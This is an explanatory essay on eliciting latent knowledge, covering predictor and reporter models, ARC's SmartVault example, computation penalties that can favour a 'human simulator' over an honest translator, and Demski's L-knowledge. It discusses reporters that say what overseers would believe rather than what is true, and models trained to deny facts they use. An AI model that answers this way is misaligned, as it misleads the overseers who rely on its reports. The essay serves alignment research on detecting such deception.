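# Whether a reporter that performs its own inference still elicits a predictor's knowledge

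## What a predictor, a reporter and an elicited fact are

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what an AI model has worked out about the world when its ordinary output doesn't show it. The usual approach is to train a second system that takes the model's internal numbers and a question, and returns an answer. Researchers treat the answers as evidence of what the model knows. This evidence becomes less reliable once the second system can reason for itself, because a correct answer may come mostly or entirely from that system's own reasoning.

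The models discussed here are neural networks, mainly language models. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies the numbers by the model's weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. This computation from input to output is called a forward pass. The numbers it produces along the way are called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the numbers in the middle, between the input and output words. Activations vary with the text, even though the weights are fixed after training. In most language models, information flows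 only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the tenth token can't reflect anything in the eleventh.

Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a formula that measures how far the model's predictions were from what came next.

The predictor is the model whose knowledge someone wants to find out (some papers call it the target or subject model). A reporter is anything that takes the predictor's activations and a question and returns an answer. It can be a full language model or something as small as a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it passes a threshold.

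The names "predictor" and "reporter" come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory. It describes a hypothetical model, the predictor, that predicts what cameras will show, for instance in a vault where a thief may have tampered with the camera. To predict the faked footage accurately, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering, but a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong. The report's baseline proposal adds a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares all the computation used to work out what is happening. People train the reporter on questions they can answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers honestly where they can't check. But a reporter could fit the training answers either by conveying what the predictor represents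 or by saying whatever a person would have believed from the footage. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later formalised the worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people or tools that grade the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. Then, even with perfect feedback on behaviour, a training strategy with no preference among equally capable systems may produce a system that imitates the graders instead of one that answers honestly.

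### What counts as knowing

All of this depends on the word "know", which Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition for and don't expect to have one for until someone solves the problem. They offer an informal checklist for judging whether a predictor "really knew" that its answer was bad. Its two central conditions are that some feature of the predictor's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation is causally responsible for the predictor achieving a lower loss.

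Gerlach, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the notice for a talk by Christiano, gives a simple example. A model trained to predict the next frame of a video may work out where the objects are and how fast they are moving, because that helps it predict. Suppose some combination of its activations rises and falls with the speed of a ball. If the model uses that combination to place the ball in the next frame, and predicts better as a result, it knows the ball's speed in the intended sense. Now suppose a probe can also recover the time of day from the activations, because they register how bright the scene is, but the model never uses the time of day itself to make its predictions. By this standard, the model doesn't know the time of day, however well the probe performs.

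The checklist also applies to the single case: on this input, the same feature must have given the predictor a better score than it would have if the other answer had been true. To rule out quibbles, further items say that the question must be clearly about the world, the rival answers must be far apart, and the predictor must have a good grasp of how people use the relevant words. The items on the checklist are not necessary conditions, and Christiano and colleagues allow that a case could meet all of them and still not look like knowledge. They leave the final decision to human judgment. This is reasonable for their purposes because the failures they study are blatant, but a reporter that does its own reasoning produces cases that are much less clear-cut.

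Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts theories of what an internal state represents by two principles. Under an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant conditions. Under a use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. The checklist's two parts closely match these principles. Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and which a neural network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which are stored in the weights until something activates them. A full list of a system's beliefs may be endless if it includes dispositional ones, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests that one could restrict the list to active attitudes. Much of the difficulty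 with reporters comes from conclusions that fall just outside that restricted list.

### The key on the truck

For example, a predictor might be a language model reading a depot's log, in which someone puts a key in box 3 and someone later loads box 3 onto a truck. The log then moves on to fuel prices. The predictor's activations hold "the key is in box 3" and "box 3 is on the truck", and each helped it predict some of the words. But predicting the log never required combining the two facts, and the predictor never computed "the key is on the truck".

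It seems that a real model can leave such an obvious conclusion undrawn, at least in a closely related case. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by changes such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple from one box to another. The text ended with an unfinished sentence, "Box 1 contains the", and they trained linear probes on the activations at its last word. Some probes were trained to predict which box each object was in. In CodeLlama-13B, these stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects that the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Other probes only had to predict whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence, and these reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

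So the model seems to gather what it needs about a box when a question about that box arrives, rather than keeping a running inventory. Tang and colleagues also tried to decode the updated contents at the words describing each change, and couldn't. A linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly, so the result doesn't prove that the inventory is absent. But linear probes for the queried box did very well on the same activations.

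In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a proposition was true in a small story world, using the activations of a language model that had processed the story. Chalmers gives "The key is in the chest" as an example of the input. A reporter for the depot log could start from facts like this.

Someone now asks the reporter whether the key is on the truck, and it correctly answers yes. The reporter could have produced this answer in several ways.

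Suppose the log instead ended with "In the back of the truck, the driver discovered the missing", and the next word was "key". A predictor that got this word right by combining the two earlier facts has done the inference itself. Its activations contain a stored conclusion, which the reporter only has to find and put into words.

With the original log, the predictor never infers that the key is on the truck. The reporter can still infer this by reading that the key is in box 3 and that box 3 is on the truck. The result is a derived conclusion, which the reporter draws from the predictor's information.

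The reporter may also ignore the activations. Perhaps it saw hundreds of depot logs in its own training, and in most of them the keys left by truck. Its "yes" is then supplied knowledge, and it would have given the same answer if the predictor had read an unrelated text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that when a language model describes another model's activations, the descriptions may often reflect the describing model's world knowledge more than the other model's. It also got strong results on a task commonly used to evaluate such systems without any access to the target model's internals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same concern about newer systems of this kind.

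An answer can also mix these sources. If the example used two chemicals in the same tank instead of the key and the truck, the predictor's activations might record both chemicals, while only the reporter had the information that they explode on contact. The answer "The tank will explode" would then be partly derived from what the predictor recorded and partly supplied by the reporter, with no clean way to assign a percentage to each.

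A "yes" doesn't show how the reporter reached it. A high score over many questions doesn't help much either, so long as all the routes lead to the same answers. Telling the routes apart requires cases where they lead to different answers. One option is to edit the activations so that they represent box 3 as being in the warehouse. A reporter that was joining the two facts should now say no, while one that was relying on its own experience of depots will still say yes. A reporter reading a stored conclusion may also still say yes, unless the edit changes that conclusion too. Another option, which *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* recommends, is to ask about things that only the predictor could have learned, for example by training it further on facts that the reporter has never seen.

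### What depends on the source

How much the source of an answer matters depends on why someone asked. If they only want to find a lost key, a conclusion the reporter derived is as useful as one the predictor had stored. It may be more useful, since it provides something the predictor had not computed.

An auditor, by contrast, needs to establish that the model itself holds a fact and acts on it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. A reporter that guessed the gender from clues in the conversation would be right about the user, but its answer would not be evidence that the model knew the gender. Likewise, if "the key is on the truck" is stored in the predictor, that is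 a sign that the predictor could already be acting on the key's location. If the reporter derived the statement, this shows only that the predictor has the facts needed to derive it. Knowledge that the reporter supplied is not evidence about the predictor.

A reporter that doesn't mention the truck apparently hasn't failed by the checklist of Christiano and colleagues, because no feature of the predictor's computation tracks the conclusion, so the reporter has nothing to withhold. Friedl and colleagues' formal definition implies that it has failed. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable given the system's beliefs, and they assume that every system makes optimal use of its model of the world. Under that assumption, the predictor already knows that the key is on the truck, whether or not it ever made the inference. The assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, and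 they acknowledge that it ignores differences in computing power. But it would also credit a system that has only stored the rules of chess with knowing the best move in every position. Christiano and colleagues' narrower standard is better for working out what a reporter contributes, because it distinguishes the predictor's inferences from the reporter's.

The source of a conclusion also determines whose reasoning has to be right. If the predictor stored the conclusion, the predictor must have inferred it correctly and the reporter must have read it correctly. If the reporter derived it, the reporter's own inference must also be correct, and that inference can go wrong even when every fact it reads is accurate. Suppose another line of the log had someone taking the key out of box 3 just before loading, and the reporter missed it. The "yes" would be false, even though the predictor might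 have had everything it needed to answer correctly. The risk is small when the reporter joins two facts about a box, but greater in a chain of twenty steps, and anyone relying on such a chain needs the same grounds for trusting the reporter as for trusting any other model that reasons.

Reporters can't be barred from inference entirely, though, because even the reporter that Christiano and colleagues hope for has to compute. In one of their examples, the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, and the reporter must search through those points to say whether an object is in the room or out of the country. This search is both translation and a small piece of inference. Proposals to limit reporters therefore restrict how much they compute, or how long and slow they may be. Christiano and colleagues consider the hardest cases to be those where a familiar human concept corresponds to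 a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. A reporter needs a lot of capacity to express such a function, and with that much capacity it can easily "make up" the structure that people were hoping to find.

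## The Alignment Research Center's proposal to penalise a reporter's computation

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would produce an honest reporter regardless of how the predictor worked internally. Several of the methods they considered penalise the reporter for its size or for the computation it does. They hoped the penalty would be much smaller for a reporter that read what the predictor had already computed than for one that inferred the answer from scratch.

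The Alignment Research Center's running example is the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and machinery, and whose camera a thief may have tampered with. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions for the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the SmartVault searches for the actions with the best score. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage. A plan that puts a convincing picture in front of the camera can then score as well as one that stops the thief. If a reporter could honestly report whether the diamond was still in the room, people could reject such a plan without understanding how it worked.

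### Two reporters with the same training score

To study the problem theoretically, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows. The probabilities at each node depend on the nodes whose arrows point to it. Inference means fixing the observed nodes at their values and calculating the probability of each possible value of the others.

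The predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage and the actions, infers the rest, and outputs its probabilities for the later footage. Any tampering it predicts is represented in the nodes in between. People have their own net, with nodes for things like robbers and diamonds. They observe the early footage, the actions and the later footage, and infer what happened.

Real networks are much messier than this, and some may even train models of their own, in which case the whole procedure might have to be repeated on those inner models. But a method that is supposed to work for every predictor has to work for this simple one. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests each idea in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, so a method can fail this test and still work on every network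 that anyone actually trains.

The Alignment Research Center hopes for a reporter that is a direct translator. For each human node that a question involves, the translator applies a function, such as the search through points in space described earlier, to the predictor's nodes and answers from the result. The predictor has already inferred where the diamond is, and the translator reuses that inference.

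The human simulator takes only the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage. It runs the human inference on them and answers with whatever a person watching would conclude. In terms of the depot log, the translator reports stored conclusions, while the simulator combines the predicted footage with supplied knowledge of how people think. The simulator, which is the wrong reporter, therefore does its own inference and ignores nearly everything the predictor computed to produce the footage.

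Both reporters fit confident human answers perfectly. If a weak AI runs the vault in the training footage, its attempts at tampering are obvious, so a person would believe the truth. The reporters differ only once a plan fools people. If a label is wrong, the simulator does better because it reproduces the mistake.

One response is to collect harder questions. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, and a reporter that imitates this observer will answer incorrectly. A reporter that checks all hundred flaws will answer correctly, but it will still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Giving people AI assistants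 would help them understand more, but the same problem would arise with attacks that they still couldn't understand. Better data makes the simulator do more inference, but never forces it to translate the predictor's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues therefore use "human simulator" for a reporter that makes the best inferences it can in the best model people could reach with a comparable amount of computation.

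### Charging for size and time

Since the answers alone can't settle which reporter training produces, the next step is to add a penalty that depends on how the reporter works. The pseudocode in the 2021 report's appendix always has the same form:

*L* = *A* + *λR*

Here *A* is the loss for bad answers, *R* is the penalty, and *λ* is the penalty's weight (0.1 in the pseudocode). Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so *A* is the same for both, and the one with the smaller *R* has the lower total loss for any positive *λ*. The size of *λ* matters only when a reporter has a smaller penalty but answers less accurately.

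If the penalty is for complexity, *R* can be the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. A simulator must contain the whole human model and a way to reason with it, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes. One could train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few definitions, but the simulator would still need the rest of the human model.

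However, the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's size depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor represents solid objects, a short rule may be enough to count the people in a room. If it represents molecules, the rule has to specify which arrangements of them form a person, and rules for atoms and fields are longer still. At some point, defining "person" could take more weights than imitating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that the progression can't go on forever, but they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks.

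A penalty on computation time targets the reporter's own inference more directly. *R* is now the time the reporter takes to answer. The simulator has to do inference in the human net even for a simple question, whereas the translator can look the answer up. The translator might also save more time when the predictor does more inference, since there is more for it to reuse.

But looking something up can take a lot of work. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which sets the rules of a contest for better ideas, describes the difficult case, in which the predictor's net can be arbitrarily large and a single node in the human's net depends on a constant fraction of it. If the predictor's net gets ten times larger, the translator has ten times as much to read.

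Christiano and colleagues give a precise version using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or travel across the grid. To determine whether an object is at some location, the translator has to match every cell in the object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly and, for large enough objects, the simulator is faster than the translator.

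### When reading costs more than reasoning

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor has *N* nodes, the answer depends on 1% of them, and the translator spends 10 steps on each node it reads. The translator then takes 0.01*N* × 10 = 0.1*N* steps. Suppose also that the simulator needs 10⁹ steps for inference in the human net, whatever the size of the predictor. The two take the same number of steps when 0.1*N* = 10⁹, which gives *N* = 10¹⁰, and the simulator takes fewer steps than the translator if the predictor is larger than that.

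| Nodes in the predictor | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | Translator, by a factor of 100 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Equal |
| 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | Simulator, by a factor of 100 |

For any predictor with more than 10¹⁰ nodes, the penalty favours the wrong reporter. Changing *λ* doesn't move this threshold, because it scales both reporters' penalties equally. A strict limit on computation doesn't help either. With 10¹² nodes, the limit has to allow 10¹¹ steps for the translator to run, and that is enough to run the simulator a hundred times.

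The example assumes that inference in the human net is easy, but it can be very hard. In the worst case, a reasoner has to go through every combination of the facts it can't see. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts have about 10⁹ combinations, and forty have about 10¹². With forty, at one step per combination, the simulator and the translator would need equal computation at about *N* = 10¹³ instead, and each further fact would double that *N*. Harder inference only raises the size at which the problem appears, though. As long as the simulator's computation stays fixed while the translator's grows with *N*, the simulator will need less once the predictor is large enough.

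The penalty would favour the translator at every predictor size only if the simulator's computation grew at least as fast as the translator's. This could happen if larger predictors solved harder inference problems and the training questions depended on the solutions. Suppose the simulator had to redo a search that took 5*N* steps. The translator would need only 0.1*N* steps, 50 times fewer for any *N*, because the predictor would already have done the search.

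A useful question needs an answer that the predictor has worked out, that the trainers can check, and that the simulator can't reach without a lot of computation. Such questions are hard to find. Recovering an encrypted message, for example, would take the simulator an impossibly long time, but the predictor can't do it either, so the translator would have no answer to read from the predictor. In the contest rules, the Alignment Research Center assumes that no person questioning the reporter can think of a useful question, but leaves open that someone designing the training method might find a trick for generating them. Christiano and colleagues considered this much more hopeful than their situation after the earlier counterexamples.

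The Alignment Research Center would also have accepted a weaker result, in which translation was only a useful step in the fastest strategy. The trained reporter would then have to contain a translator somewhere, even if it sometimes did something else with the translation. One could try to extract the translator and discard the rest.

### Charging for late activations

The time penalty counts only what the reporter does. Christiano and colleagues also considered charging it for the predictor's work, depending on how late in the computation the activations it reads appear:

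*L* = *A* + *λ*(*P* + *C*)

*P* is the computation the predictor needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads, and *C* is the reporter's own computation. The predicted footage is the last thing the predictor computes (the most "downstream", in the proposal's terms). *P* therefore covers the predictor's entire run if the reporter needs the footage, whereas a translator needs only the part of the run up to the point where the predictor has computed the fact in question.

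For example, a robber might steal the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. Suppose the predictor simulates an hour in chronological order, with the theft at minute 10 and the rip at minute 50. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone after running ten minutes of the simulation, but the simulator has to run at least fifty, because what people will believe depends on whether the screen rips.

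Without the term *C*, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, keeping *P* close to zero, and then redo the whole prediction itself. A rule meant to keep the reporter close to the predictor's intermediate results would then encourage the reporter to do all of the inference.

The appendix uses the same measure of computation time for both penalties. The reporter receives the inputs and the random numbers that the predictor uses to pick one possible outcome. It has to recompute anything else it needs, so even an honest reporter repeats some of the predictor's inference. Its answers still reflect the predictor's knowledge because it follows the same steps, which means inference inside a reporter isn't a fault in itself.

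The counterexample is a situation in which people's beliefs are settled before the facts are. Suppose that at minute 5 the robber alters the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and at minute 10 the robber will take the real one if nobody is going to notice. At minute 5, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. It would need only five minutes of simulation, while the translator would need ten. Belief and truth agree on the training questions, so this shortcut never gives a wrong answer in training, and the penalty favours it whenever it saves any computation time.

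This reporter contains something like a translator, since it can recognise that the diamond really is safe. If the trainers knew what the shortcut was, they could remove it and keep the rest. In general they wouldn't know, so Christiano and colleagues suggest having people, with AI help, learn the useful shortcuts and the translation in a form that people can take apart. They think there is a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough to make this possible.

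### Checking against other predictors and other inputs

A simulator reads little besides the footage, so it would work just as well with any other predictor that represents footage in the same way. A translator depends more on how one particular predictor works. If it checks whether node 38 equals node 187, its answers become meaningless with a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors.

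A simulator could avoid this penalty if it had memorised what its own predictor looks like. Before each answer, it would check one or two random nodes and give nonsense if they didn't match what it had memorised. The checks take almost no time. Memorising the predictor takes extra weights, but not many if the predictor has a short description, as a physics simulation might when the same few laws apply to every atom.

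Several contest entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. If the footage is the same in two states, a simulator gives the same answers in both, while a translator can tell them apart. This resembles the test of editing the activations for the depot log. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a reporter that would earn the reward without translating anything. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then picks one by using the predictor's activations as arbitrary numbers. Its answers depend on the activations but convey none of their content. An edit therefore has to change the answers in the way the edit implies. Abram Demski's prize-winning entry tried to build this requirement into the training.

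Another approach is to compare answers across many inputs. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, repeatedly accessing one location in memory looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. Of 100 plans that include this action, the predictor expects tampering in 49 and a successful defence of the diamond in 1, so the diamond looks safe in about 50. People don't know that the action matters, so when they see a safe-looking diamond, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. A simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25 of the plans and a successful defence in about 25, and hardly ever both. If the two events were unrelated, both would happen in about 6. The lack of overlap comes from reasoning backwards from the footage, and a translator's answers wouldn't show it, so trainers could penalise it.

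A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong, but an intermediate model only twice the size of the human model might reveal those errors, without the need to run the full predictor on many inputs. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, running the intermediate model many times would still take very little computation compared with translation. The Alignment Research Center says this argument is far from watertight, and that some consistency check could still give translation a large advantage.

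### Limiting what the reporter can read

The contest drew 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. One group of proposals limits which of the predictor's activations the reporter can read. This relies on a difference between the two reporters, as the simulator needs the footage while the translator needs the intermediate results that led to it.

Some entries let the reporter choose which activations to read and penalise it for each one. Others train a second model, a reconstructor, to work out the footage from the same activations, and penalise the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. The Alignment Research Center responds to both with a variant of the case in which a robber alters the camera. On some inputs, the reporter can predict what people will believe from a few activations but needs more to find out the truth. The activations that reveal what people will believe may also reveal less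 of the footage than those that reveal the truth.

The trainers could remove this choice by giving the reporter a short, fixed list of activations for each question. That works only if the predictor stores each kind of fact in a predictable place. It might store a list of claims in some internal language, in the order it added them. In the depot log, "the key is in box 3" could be the fortieth claim on one day and the ninetieth on another. A reporter that always read the same place in the list would miss it.

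Another suggestion was to train many reporters, each on a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. This is unlikely to work if translation needs many more activations than simulation does. If the translator needs a million particular activations and the simulator needs a hundred others, the trainers could remove only about one activation in 1.4 million if they wanted to keep all of the translator's million in half of the subsets. At that rate, the simulator would lose an activation it needs in only about 7 of every 100,000 subsets.

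Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant called "P", won prizes for proposing to compress the predictor's state instead. A compressor model would turn the state into a smaller summary, sufficient to answer a large set of questions but not to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, a reporter should have difficulty working out what a person would believe.

The compressor has the footage, though, so it could run the human simulation itself and store the person's answers in the summary, where the reporter would only have to read them. A test of the reporter alone would find no inference, because the compressor would already have done it all. This would even take less storage than translation, since the summary could leave out everything that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that this approach is feasible, because the simplest version has to go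 through every possible world. It expects the best compressor to do something like translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

The compressor could use its model of people to build tidy variables for the diamond and the robber, which people inspecting the summary might mistake for the predictor's own concepts. This is an example of the made-up structure that Christiano and colleagues warn about. They think researchers who inspect networks by hand face the same problem and need rules for deciding which of several interpretations adds the least made-up structure. Those rules would be penalties of the kind Christiano and colleagues were trying to define.

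Another group of prize-winning proposals starts with a weak predictor and strengthens it in stages. In the numerical example, the translator incurs a much smaller penalty when *N* is small, so training should find it at the start. After that, the trainers would penalise the reporter only for how much it changes between stages, and a small update to a translator should incur a smaller penalty than a switch to a simulator. But at some stage the predictor may begin to predict in a new way, for instance by tracking whole moving objects in the Game of Life as well as single cells. The translator then needs a new part, and adding a simulator for the new method could incur a smaller penalty. The Alignment Research Center expects this to produce a reporter that answers honestly about some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a human for the rest.

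The penalties could still be used in practice despite these failures. If Christiano and colleagues had to make a powerful system safe at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A simulator reproduces only what a person would have said, so an alarming answer that no person would have given is worth taking seriously, even if most of the other reporters disagree.

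### The shift to explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains that by November 2022 the Center was working almost entirely on another idea from the 2021 report. The idea is to find out why the predictor expects to see a diamond on camera. Normally, the reason is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake between two frames, the predicted footage is the same but the usual explanation no longer applies. A method that detected this could flag the plan without choosing between reporters by how much computation they use, although finding the explanation might itself be very hard.

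In the same post, the Alignment Research Center says that existing models don't pose hard instances of the elicitation problem. It describes several small test problems, including one with a diamond in a grid world, and sees very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in any of them. This judgment about the models of 2022 implies that their success with ordinary training would have been weak evidence about whether the counterexamples hold for much larger predictors.

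The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that no penalty will help if training can't find a reporter that recognises tampering, even if the loss function rewards honest answers. Similarly, rewarding a program for identifying primes would be useless if no simple and efficient test for primes existed.

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists most of the approaches from 2021 as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of the Center's researchers, reports that their replacement, the search for abnormal reasons, is now mostly a low priority while the Center works on explaining why models perform well at all, and that nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive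 director still expects such explanations to help define better training losses, based on the causes of the patterns in a model's predictions. The Center has spent little time on this recently because finding the explanations will probably be the main obstacle.

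## Abram Demski's limit on a reporter's length and running time

The Alignment Research Center wanted its computation penalties to steer training towards a translator. In March 2022, the alignment researcher Abram Demski instead used a limit on computation to define what the predictor knows. By his definition, the predictor knows a fact if a short, fast program could work it out from a record of the predictor's computation. If a reporter left out a fact that only a very long or very slow program could work out, it wouldn't be hiding anything the predictor knew.

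Demski needed a definition because Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even if the correct translation took arbitrarily large amounts of computation. Demski argued that no practical method could find a translator that slow, so someone has to either show that the case can't arise or narrow the problem to exclude it. A method that searches for a translator usually has to run the candidates, so proving that the search finishes in reasonable time would come close to proving that the translator is fast, at least on the training questions. Since no such method exists yet, Demski tried to bound the translator directly. The bound depends on how much the translator has to report, and Demski described three levels of knowledge that require progressively less of it.

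### Dominoes, an encrypted book and water demons

The most demanding level counts as knowledge everything that correlates with the predictor's internal state. If the predictor knows how a row of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to know how they will fall.

Demski's earlier post *ELK Thought Dump* explains the appeal of correlation. It starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge is a true belief that the person wouldn't hold if it were false and would hold if it were true. Suppose the predictor sees the first domino tip over and correctly expects the last one to fall. If someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so a test based on such interventions would imply that it never knew the domino would fall. Demski preferred to ask how reliably the belief and the fact occur together, and by that test the predictor does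 know.

But the predictor might have recorded the push and the position of every domino without working out what would happen next. Its state would still correlate with the fall of the last domino, so it would still count as knowing, and the reporter would have to do the physics. Friedl and colleagues give Neptune as an example of a hidden cause. Astronomers calculated its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope about one degree from the calculated position. If correlation were enough for knowledge, anyone with good records of Uranus's orbit would already have known where Neptune was.

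*ELK Thought Dump* also says that a reporter of this kind would need a probability distribution covering both the predictor's whole computation and every event people might ask about. The reporter would then fix the computation at its actual values and calculate the probability of each event, which could mean going through a great many possible worlds. The distribution would also have to specify in advance how human concepts apply to unfamiliar descriptions of the world, which is most of the translation problem. Demski wanted a distribution with less reasoning power, so that the reporter would know only what the predictor knows, but couldn't say how much less it should have.

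At the next level, the predictor knows a fact only if a computationally close version of the predictor could report it. Demski imagines owning a book that explains SuperSort, a fictional sorting algorithm faster than any real one. When someone asks for help speeding up a program, the owner can look up SuperSort and use it, so in a practical sense the owner knows how to write it. If the book were encrypted, the owner would have to try something else. If the text is long and the key is short, usually only one key produces readable English. The encrypted copy then determines the contents as fully as the plain one, so correlation can't distinguish them.

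The least demanding level also requires the predictor to know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. A computationally close version of this person could give a chemist's answers, but the person may not know this. Demski suggests that deception requires such self-knowledge, since a deceiver has to know that it could have told the truth. A method that elicited only this knowledge might prevent deception without solving the harder versions of the problem. It might also limit the work of finding the translator, not just of running it, though perhaps with a weaker guarantee of safety. Demski had no formal definition for this level.

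### L-knowledge

Demski did propose a formal definition for the level with the encrypted book. Take a yes-or-no fact *X*, and a program that reads the predictor's execution trace, the record of what it computed in a given situation. The program outputs two bits. The first indicates whether the program can decide *X* in this situation. If it can, the second gives the answer, which must be correct in every situation where the program chooses to answer. If the program is *K* bits long and runs for *T* steps, the predictor has *L*-knowledge of *X* in a given situation when the first bit is "yes" and

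*K* + log *T* < *L*

With logarithms in base 2, doubling the running time adds 1 to the total. A 6-bit program that runs for 8 steps has a total of 6 + 3 = 9.

The first bit lets the program decline to answer, as it can in the depot example for logs that never mention a key. Without this option, the predictor wouldn't count as knowing the key's location in any log if even one log didn't settle where the key was. Requiring a correct answer only for the log in question would be too lenient, because for any fact, either a very short program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" would be right.

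Demski noticed that the opt-out bit allows a similar trick. A program can recognise one situation, give an answer that its programmer built in, and opt out everywhere else. Suppose 300 bits can distinguish one depot log from all the others. A program of perhaps 400 bits could then answer any yes-or-no question about that day, including whether the driver had eggs for breakfast, even if the log never mentioned breakfast. With a budget of 1,000 bits, the predictor would count as knowing about the eggs, although the answer would be supplied knowledge. Demski accepted the loophole, partly because the budget it requires depends on how hard the situation is to recognise.

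The formula comes from a measure that Leonid Levin introduced. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) defines this measure as the smallest value of program length plus the logarithm of running time among all programs that print a given string. There are 2*ᴷ* strings of *K* bits, so running every program of that length for *T* steps takes 2*ᴷ* × *T* steps, and the logarithm of that number is *K* + log *T*. The formula thus measures roughly how much work it would take to find the program by brute force.

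Lu and Oliveira give the example of constructing a prime number with *n* binary digits. If such primes score low on Levin's measure, a search through short programs will find one quickly, because it can test each output and stop at a prime. A search for a translator has no comparable test, since people can't check the answers that matter most. Demski acknowledged that a translator might be easy to run but intractable to find.

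### What the logarithm lets in

Demski gave no numerical example. The one here uses invented numbers, and neither it nor the conclusions drawn from it are Demski's.

Suppose an honest translator is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. Its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 1,030, so the limit *L* has to be higher than that. Suppose also that the predictor's trace contains the encrypted SuperSort book, and that the key is 128 bits long. A 500-bit program could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, spend 2¹² steps on each, and opt out unless exactly one of them produced readable text. It would run for 2¹⁴⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps per second about three million times the age of the universe. But its sum is only 500 + 140 = 640, which is below *L*.

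Any limit that allows the translator therefore also allows brute-force decryption, and the predictor counts as knowing what the encrypted book says. A 256-bit key would raise the total only to 768. The problem is worse for more realistic reporters. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights has a length of 16 million bits, so even 2³⁰⁰ steps would barely change its total.

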